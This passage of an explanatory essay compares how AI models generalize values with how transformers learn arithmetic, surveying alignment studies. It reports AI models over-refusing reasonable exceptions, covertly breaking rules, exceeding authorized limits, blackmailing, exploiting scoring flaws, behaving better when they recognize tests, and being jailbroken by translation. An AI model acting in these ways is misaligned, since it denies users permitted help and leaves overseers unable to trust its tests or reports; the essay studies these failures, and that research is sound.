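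According to *PRISM* (2025), OpenAI reported that the method reduced unnecessary refusals while making the model harder to manipulate. *PRISM* also points out that a model trained this way may reason badly where the policy is incomplete or ambiguous. In 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues used the method to reduce covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model from 13 to 0.4 percent in tests unlike the training. But the trained model remarked more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness accounted for part of the improvement.

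Others have tested their own versions of the method on open-weight models. Li and colleagues' chats with written reasoning were one. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) started from Qwen3.6-27B, which behaved badly in 79.1 percent of the email dilemmas. Deliberative alignment reduced this to 11.6 percent with fine-tuning and 25.1 percent with reinforcement learning. These versions used only part of OpenAI's procedure, so they don't show how well OpenAI's own models would do.

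Zhang and colleagues did better by having the model write its own training tasks. It wrote pairs of chat dilemmas that differed in one important fact, such as whether someone had given permission, and a marking scheme for each. It generated several answers to each dilemma, graded them against the scheme and a spec, and was trained on the best ones. This reduced misaligned behaviour in the email dilemmas to 3.8 percent, although the training data contained only single questions and answers.

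When the researchers turned off written reasoning, the trained model's rate rose from 3.8 to 38.4 percent, while the original model's rose only from 79.1 to 84.0 percent. More than half of the improvement from training therefore remained without written reasoning, and the rest depended on it.

The study also found that a spec listing only the titles of its principles helped less than one that explained them, as Li and colleagues had found with bare rules. But a spec with detailed rules and no reasons did about as well as the one with explanations. Both studies found that detail helps, but they give weaker evidence that reasons help more than equally detailed rules.

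### When people would make an exception

Departing from a rule is always an error in arithmetic, but it can be the right choice with an instruction such as "don't pay more than $10 for the flour". In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) asked 303 people and a range of language models to decide cases like this. When the flour cost $10.01 and a friend needed it for a birthday cake, 92.3 percent of people chose to buy it, while the models almost always refused.

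The researchers measured the average gap between each model's refusal rate and people's across many cases. Asking GPT-4o to apply an ethical theory didn't meaningfully narrow its gap. They then fine-tuned models on either people's yes-or-no decisions or decisions with explanations.

| Average distance from people's refusal rate | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 42.6% | 37.4% |
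| Decisions only | 29.3% | 16.2% |
| Decisions with explanations | 15.9% | 21.9% |
| Decisions with explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6% | 15.8% |

GPT-4o learned more from explanations, even though it received only 50 per scenario, compared with 303 bare decisions. Gemini did slightly better with bare decisions, so explanations are not always necessary. Both models applied what they learned from explanations to scenarios they had not trained on. The researchers checked and found that less frequent refusals did not explain this improvement.

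After fine-tuning on explanations, GPT-4o almost always bought the flour, giving reasons such as "It's only a penny more". That reason identifies the feature that matters, which is how far the purchase exceeds the limit. An explanation can state such a feature directly, whereas a model trained only on yes-or-no answers has to infer it from many cases. This may be why explanations helped GPT-4o most, though the study did not test what the models had learned internally.

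### What survives later training

Developers usually train a model further after teaching it good conduct. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained four small open-weight models first for safety and then for helpfulness, using simulated tasks with tools. One task was to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug, but the instructions didn't specify the new dose. Before safety training, Qwen2.5-7B guessed a dose and entered it in the patient's records, but afterwards it asked for the dose.

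Plaut measured persistence as

(safety after both − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only).

A value of 1 means the helpfulness training removed none of the gain in safety, and 0 means it removed all of the gain. The average was 0.84. When the safety training came second, it removed almost all of the gain in helpfulness. None of the trained models became both very safe and very helpful, even when Plaut trained for both at once. The study covers one training method and one set of tasks, and Plaut hasn't ruled out that the helpfulness training was weak.

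Earlier studies of chat models found that safety training was easy to undo, sometimes with a small number of harmful examples. The difference may depend on how much the later training conflicts with the earlier training. Asking for a missing dose is also fairly helpful, so training for helpfulness does little to discourage it, whereas the 164 altered examples directly contradicted the charter.

The results for reinforcement learning partly fit this explanation. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but their reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour. Baines and colleagues used rewards consistent with both following the charter and seeking profit. After this training, the documents changed how often Gemma 4 26B followed the charter by only 8 percent, compared with 34 percent after ordinary fine-tuning.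 When they let the model reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a less encouraging test. The researchers midtrained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs behaving well, and another on documents about AIs behaving badly. The documents came from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which had found that such texts could make a model behave better or worse. After reasoning training on mathematics and code, the two copies still differed on questions close to the documents. They did not differ consistently in realistic chats, and their average scores as agents were about the same.

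In chats, both copies did at least as well as a model trained on neither set. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by making the topic of AI misbehaviour more prominent, however the stories ended. The result doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, because these documents described invented incidents and did not explain a spec. But it shows that training on stories about well-behaved AIs is not enough to make values extend to new situations.

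Besides documents and explanations, rewards can also produce broad improvement. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded an OpenAI model for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios from several fields. They report broad gains across more than 50 evaluations that differed from the training, and the model also became harder to steer towards harm with hostile prompts.

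### Learning a principle or choosing a character

A model might behave better in many situations without having learned a new principle. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic proposed in 2026 that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. *Story Imprinting* (2026) calls this the Persona Selection Model. On this view, three million tokens of good advice made Claude more likely to play a thoughtful and honest character, without teaching it why blackmail is wrong. The model had already learned in pretraining that such a character wouldn't blackmail anyone.

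Several findings support this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a dilemma about sabotaging cancer research when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its safety training was partly tied to the Claude character. *Story Imprinting* fine-tuned models on stories about human characters and found that the characters' traits could carry over to the assistant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found internal directions associated with character traits within the first 0.22 percent of one model's pretraining. Later training changed how strongly the model expressed these traits but did not erase the directions. OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment also found a direction for morally bad characters, which is consistent with this explanation.

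Character selection would also explain why the methods worked so unevenly. Honesty and respect for human decisions are familiar traits of characters in ordinary text, so a few examples may be enough to bring them out. The trading charter was invented, so no character in the pretraining data followed it. The model had to learn each clause from scratch, and it learned the ones without demonstrations poorly. Nobody has directly compared familiar traits with invented rules, and the studies also used different models and amounts of training.

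The two explanations are compatible, since a character could include a principle that the model applies consistently. But if training mostly selects a character, the model's conduct in a new situation depends on what its pretraining text suggests such a character would do there. According to *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), an assistant assembled from fragments of many people's writing may inherit values nobody intended. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), new training changes behavior more widely when its context is close to the model's default character, so the same examples could have broad or narrow effects.

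Arithmetic offers a partial parallel. After fine-tuning on short sums, SmolLM could extend addition to longer numbers only if it had first trained on enough ordinary text. In both cases, a small amount of training seems to draw on something the model already had.

### Likenesses to the methods that worked for sums

The best-supported similarity between learning arithmetic and learning values is that both generalize better when the training examples vary. A network trained on sums with the plus sign always in third place failed when the sign moved, and a model trained to behave well only in plain chats behaved worse when it had tools. In the card game with changed rules, varying the instructions helped the model follow new ones. Adding useless tools to safety training had a similar but small effect.

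Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routine Compliance*, trained models on 72,000 trick questions, such as whether a lighter wallet means its owner is healthier. Fewer than 1 percent of the questions fell into a safety category. In one model with 7 billion weights, unsafe or controversial answers to disguised harmful requests fell from 37.8 to 25.2 percent when this training came before ordinary safety training. Like practice with unusual carries, this training penalizes relying on what a problem looks like. But the trick questions alone slightly worsened another model's results on one of the tests, and nobody has shown that the two kinds of practice work the same way.

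Written steps help in both arithmetic and ethical reasoning, as the rise to 38.4 percent without reasoning shows. Each step in a sum is right or wrong, and anyone can check whether the next one follows from it. Ethical reasoning is harder to check because a model can start from a true principle and still arrive at a harmful act, as the models that misused their rules did, and there is no table of 200 cases for checking each step.

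The comparison with supplied structure is only suggestive. Position coupling marks the matching digits in every sum, including the test sums, whereas a model trained on a constitution has to recognize which principle applies to a new situation. The closest arithmetic counterpart is the extra penalty for wrong column totals that taught a network to multiply. Like that penalty, an explanation of why someone made an exception can show the model which quantity the answer depends on. But Bai and colleagues also looked for the column totals in their networks' internal states, while the studies of explanations measured only the models' behavior.

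## How far does the comparison between arithmetic and values hold?

The argument from arithmetic to values is easier to judge with its steps written out:

1. Networks trained on a finite set of sums often learn something other than addition that gives the same answers on those sums.
2. High scores on familiar sums don't show whether this has happened.
3. Developers also train values on finite sets of examples, and test them mostly in conditions like those of training.
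4. Whatever leads networks to the wrong rule for sums also operates when they learn values.
5. A model that has learned the wrong principle will at some point meet a situation where following it does serious harm.
6. We should therefore expect serious failures even from models whose values have tested well.

The first three steps support a weaker conclusion, that a model's good conduct in familiar conditions doesn't establish what it has learned. Concluding that we should expect serious failure also requires steps 4 and 5, and most of the disagreement is about those two steps.

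The evidence for the first two steps is strong if they are read as claims about what often happens, not what always happens. Once a network had help matching the digits, training on short sums usually produced a procedure that worked on much longer ones. Step 3 also mostly holds. The chats about cheese fitted two different values equally well, just as short sums fit more than one rule. A developer can't find out which rule or value a model learned just by asking it. Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying digits when it had added in another way, and the model that assigned crews to voyages endorsed its charter while choosing the cheapest crew.

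### Where sums and values differ

Many failures on long sums come from the way a transformer locates the digits it needs. Decisions about honesty don't depend on finding a fact at an exact token position, so these failures, which are specific to a particular architecture and format, are weak evidence about values. The nearest counterpart is that models follow old instructions less reliably in long conversations, if this happens because those instructions get less attention.

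The carry flag is a better guide because it came from training sums in which the hundreds digit always matched the carry, and data about conduct can have the same kind of fault. For instance, every example of good behaviour might be a chat without tools. Step 4 is therefore true of only some causes.

Pretraining also covers values better than it covers arithmetic. A given pair of 20-digit numbers will almost never have appeared in a model's training text, while novels, court judgments and advice columns are full of people explaining why an action was right or wrong. A model learning to behave well therefore starts with far more relevant material than a small transformer learning to add. But the training text also contains stories of AIs that turn on people, and a model can know what people approve of without acting on it.

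Values also differ from addition in that they often don't give an exact answer. When thoughtful people disagree about a case, there may be no single right decision for the model to miss. The comparison is closer for constraints than for values such as kindness, because a constraint like "Do not use more than the authorized amount" gives a right answer in nearly every case.

Step 5 depends on how much a small error matters. One wrong digit makes a sum wrong, but a reply that is slightly too blunt may still be a good reply. Other errors do more damage, such as deleting the wrong database, and an agent that takes thousands of actions has many chances to make one.

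A model might also notice a lapse and correct it. A model that goes wrong in one decision out of 1,000 would get through 1,000 decisions without a lapse only 37 percent of the time. If it caught and corrected nine lapses out of ten, it would finish with none uncorrected about 90 percent of the time. This works well for slips but much less well for a missing principle, because a model that didn't see that a decision involved someone's privacy probably won't see it on a second look either. Some lapses also can't be corrected even when the model notices them, because the action can't be undone.

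### What makes values harder

Conduct has no answer key, so developers rely on people or other models to judge answers, and these judges may reward answers for looking good. Developers also can't produce a million new moral dilemmas with reliable solutions.

Tests with random sums also leave out anyone trying to make the model fail. The four-column shortcut for carries almost never fails on random digits, but someone could make it fail by choosing sums with long runs of nines. People do look for such cases in models' values. In December 2025, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, there was still some way around the safeguards of every system the institute had tested. The time needed to find a general method had risen from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, which is a large improvement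 but not enough to stop a determined person.

Correct steps in column addition always produce a correct sum, but a series of acceptable actions can produce an unacceptable result, as *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* (2025) argues. Its example is an espionage campaign in which attackers split their work into small tasks that looked innocent and told Claude it was working for a legitimate security firm. Claude carried out the tasks without seeing what they were for. A model could apply a sound principle to every request it receives and still contribute to serious harm.

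### Models that recognize tests

A moral dilemma may look different when someone is testing the model, while a sum looks the same either way. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, note that models often recognize an evaluation, say so in writing and guess at what it is testing. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when someone is evaluating them.

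Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the model does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave two Claude models a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. Fable 5.2 also rarely cheated on most of the other trap tasks, yet it exploited flaws in the scoring of an ordinary programming task. The work took a few days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

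Hsu and Arnesen got a different result in a larger comparison, which used long tasks where an agent comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six of their models did worse in evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for had a large effect, whose direction depended on whether the researchers named the right objective or a wrong one.

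The two results may be compatible, because the line that changed Fable 5.2's conduct also described what the benchmark measured. Either way, a score can reflect a model's guess about what the tester wants, which can raise or lower it. The arithmetic experiments don't raise this problem. Monitoring agents in real use could catch some of what tests miss, but the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

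### Safe or "saferous"

In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue", which applies to things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so we can't tell from past emeralds alone which colour to expect after the date. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) adapt the puzzle to AI safety. They define "saferous" as safe while *E* holds and dangerous otherwise, where *E* is any condition that holds throughout training and stops holding once people use the model. Because *E* holds throughout training, a developer who trains a model on safe responses also trains it on saferous ones.

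This is a close relative of quus, but Ebtekar and colleagues connect it to a general theorem about learning. Suppose a function takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns another, and we know that it turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these facts, and they are split equally among all 19 possible answers for 0. Most people would guess

*f*(*x*) = *x*,

which gives 0. But the following function fits just as well and gives 9:

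*f*(*x*) = *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11), keeping the remainder after division by 19.

Any learner that does better than chance must favour some functions before it sees the data. Earlier successes don't justify this preference, because expecting them to continue is another guess of the same kind.

Their answer is to favour what is accessible, meaning what a short program could compute from the information the learner already has. They build on Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that no computer can fully carry out. It considers every possible program and halves a program's starting weight for each extra bit of length. We could pick the function *f*(*x*) = *x* after a single example, but nobody would arrive at the other function without building in all three examples.

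This suggests that the weight of saferous relative to safe depends on how long *E* takes to describe and whether the training data includes examples in which *E* doesn't hold. If describing *E* takes ten extra bits, the saferous program starts with 1/1,024 of the weight of the safe one. A million training examples in which *E* holds won't change that ratio, since both programs fit them equally well. A few safe examples in which *E* doesn't hold would count heavily against saferous, much as moving the coin in 2 percent of CoinRun's levels made a large difference.

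It would be odd for a network's behavior to depend on an arbitrary date, but it could easily learn to depend on other conditions. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that most jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, can be seen as introducing such a condition. In 2023, for example, Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues got GPT-4 to answer harmful requests by translating them into languages such as Zulu. A model that already distinguishes tests from real use could also easily behave differently depending on whether it is being tested.

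Comparing a model with the ideal learner is also a way to tell whether a failure comes from the algorithm or the data. Image classifiers sometimes tell water birds from land birds by the background. If an ideal learner trained on the same pictures would do the same, a better algorithm won't help, and the developer has to supply the missing information. But nobody can run the ideal learner, and the evidence that real networks resemble it is preliminary. Ebtekar and colleagues leave a full theory of safety to future work, so the grue argument shows that training doesn't settle how a model will behave, but not how often models turn out saferous.

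### How many requirements must a model see?

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, turn the question into one about numbers. No single score captures what we want from a model, so they replace it with a large collection of specific requirements, which they call proxies. Each has a way of scoring mistakes (ℓ), a range of situations (*D*) and a largest acceptable average score (*τ*). The aim is to minimize

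the probability that a randomly chosen requirement has an average ℓ over *D* greater than *τ*.

They call this Aligned-PAC learning, after "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, the standard theory of how well results on a sample carry over to new examples. In Aligned-PAC learning, the results must also carry over to new requirements.

The main example is a self-driving car trained to imitate people. One model might predict steering on wide roads slightly better than another but hit obstacles much more often. Its average score could still be better because obstacles are rare. If a model has to meet separate requirements for wide roads and obstacles, doing better on wide roads can't make up for failing the obstacle requirement.

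Checking a finished model takes few tests. Suppose we score mistakes from 0 to 1 and want to catch any model that exceeds the limit by more than 0.1 on over 5 percent of requirements. One of their theorems shows that if we draw 120 new requirements at random and try the model on 35 situations for each, 4,200 in all, such a model has at most a 5 percent chance of passing all 120. To catch models that fail on over 1 percent, we need 600 requirements. These numbers don't depend on the size of the model.

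Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open the separate question of how many requirements a model must see in training to do well on unseen ones. Simple bounds exist for choosing from a finite list of models, but they are useless for models of realistic size. For a network with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each, the standard calculation gives a minimum of more than a trillion requirements to estimate the failure rate within 5 percentage points. Worst-case guarantees for length generalization have the same problem.

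The check also has conditions that are hard to meet for values. Someone has to write a collection of requirements that represents what we care about, and a thousand near-copies of one requirement would add little. If an AI model writes the requirements, it may share the tested model's blind spots. A developer who changes the model after a failure needs new requirements for the next check. The guarantee covers only requirements drawn at random, so it doesn't protect against someone who searches for one the model fails.

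### Would good heuristics be enough?

Some researchers think heuristics for good conduct could be enough, even if they are all that models may learn. Beren Millidge argued in 2024 that judging whether an outcome is good is simpler than bringing it about, and that models learn human values with almost no extra training because people write about them so much. Others add that even if models learn everything as bags of heuristics, those for values should be easier to learn than those for difficult skills. A small amount of advice nearly stopped Claude from blackmailing people, which fits this view. However, some agents copied a teacher's skill on new tasks better than they copied its safety, which counts against it.

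The opposing view is that values tolerate error as little as arithmetic does, because an approximation to human values fails when a capable system optimizes hard for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that value is fragile. A future shaped by nearly all our values, but without our dislike of boredom, might repeat one pleasant experience forever. He later compared this to dialling a phone number, where getting nine of the ten digits right doesn't reach someone 90 percent like your friend.

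Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured a small version of the effect in 2022. They used one reward model (a network that scores answers) in place of human judgment and trained others to imitate it. When they picked the answers that an imitation scored highest, the true score followed

*d*(*α* − *βd*),

where *d* measures how far the selection has moved from the model's usual answers, and *α* and *β* are constants. The true score rises until *d* = *α*/2*β* and then falls, while the imitation's score keeps rising. Larger imitations held up better, so a closer approximation does help. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua likewise expect more capable models to exploit subtler gaps.

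These positions partly concern different uses, and heuristics that are good enough for giving advice in a chat may not be good enough for an agent pursuing a reward. A model giving advice is under little pressure to exploit flaws in its own idea of good advice. An agent that earns more reward by exceeding its authorized limit is under constant pressure to find a way past it. Shen's agent usually exceeded its limit until a penalty removed the gain.

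A third position is that rules and heuristics differ only in degree. In 1988 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky argued that rules describe a neural network's behaviour approximately, as Newton's laws describe objects that follow quantum mechanics. The Aligned-PAC objective suits this view because it measures the share of requirements a model violates, regardless of whether the model has "the" principle. The arithmetic results partly support the view, since the networks handled anywhere from a few extra digits to hundreds. But two models that fail equally often can fail in different circumstances. One might make occasional mistakes anywhere, while the other always fails when *E* stops holding, and an attacker could reliably exploit only the second.

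### Tests of values modelled on tests of sums

Suppose a developer trains a model not to pass on private information without permission, using chats in which a user asks for that information outright. A longer sum corresponds to an agent's task that has many more chances to leak something and in which the relevant facts arrive in separate emails. The developer should record where the first leak occurs as well as how many tasks contain one. A model that leaks at 1 percent of opportunities will fail 18 percent of tasks with 20 opportunities, and the same model will fail 87 percent of tasks with 200. If leaks instead become much more common just beyond the length of the training chats, the model has probably learned something tied to that length.

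Swapping operands in arithmetic corresponds to changing a detail of a request that shouldn't matter, such as the person's name, the language, or a line announcing a test. If the model's decision changes, that is good evidence that it relies on a proxy. The developer also needs pairs of requests that differ in something that does matter, such as whether the person gave permission, because a model that refuses every request would pass the first test. Designing these pairs is harder than with sums because people must first agree on which details are relevant.

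Shintani's experiment suggests leaving a whole kind of case out of training and then testing the model on it. The developer could do this with medical information, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua recommend the same for requirements. If the model passes, its conduct extends beyond the kinds of case in training, but it might have behaved that way before its privacy training. Running the same test on the model before that training would show how much the training added. If the model fails, the developer should check whether it can recognize medical information as private, because if it can't, it may lack that knowledge rather than the principle.

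A test is more informative when it checks for a specific rival rule. The networks that dropped leading digits scored almost exactly one third modulo 150, as their rival rule predicted. Similarly, the developer might suspect that the model refuses only when a request contains words like "private" or "confidential". Suppose every test request calls for refusal, but only a third contain such words. A model following the principle would refuse every time, while one following the rival rule would refuse a third of the time. A refusal rate near one third, with the refusals on the requests containing those words, would tell the developer much more than a low score alone.

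Repeating a failed case ten times helps separate slips from wrong principles, as it did for sums in the two Llama models. A leak that happens once in ten attempts looks like a principle applied unreliably, while one that happens every time needs another explanation. The developer can also show the model a record of its own actions in a new conversation and ask whether any of them broke a rule, mixing in records without leaks so the question doesn't give away the answer. If the model picks out the leaks, it can recognize the principle but didn't apply it, and having the model routinely review each action first might help. Such a review won't help if the model misses the leaks in the records.

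Finally, researchers could test for a shared mechanism, as they did by moving the result of 6 + 8 between sums and questions about months. They could find the internal state that represents "this person gave permission" in chats, copy it into an agent's task where nobody gave permission, and see whether the agent shares the information. If it does, the two settings use the same representation of permission, which gives some reason to expect the training to carry over. If the change affects only chats, the agent may be relying on something that the chat training did not change.
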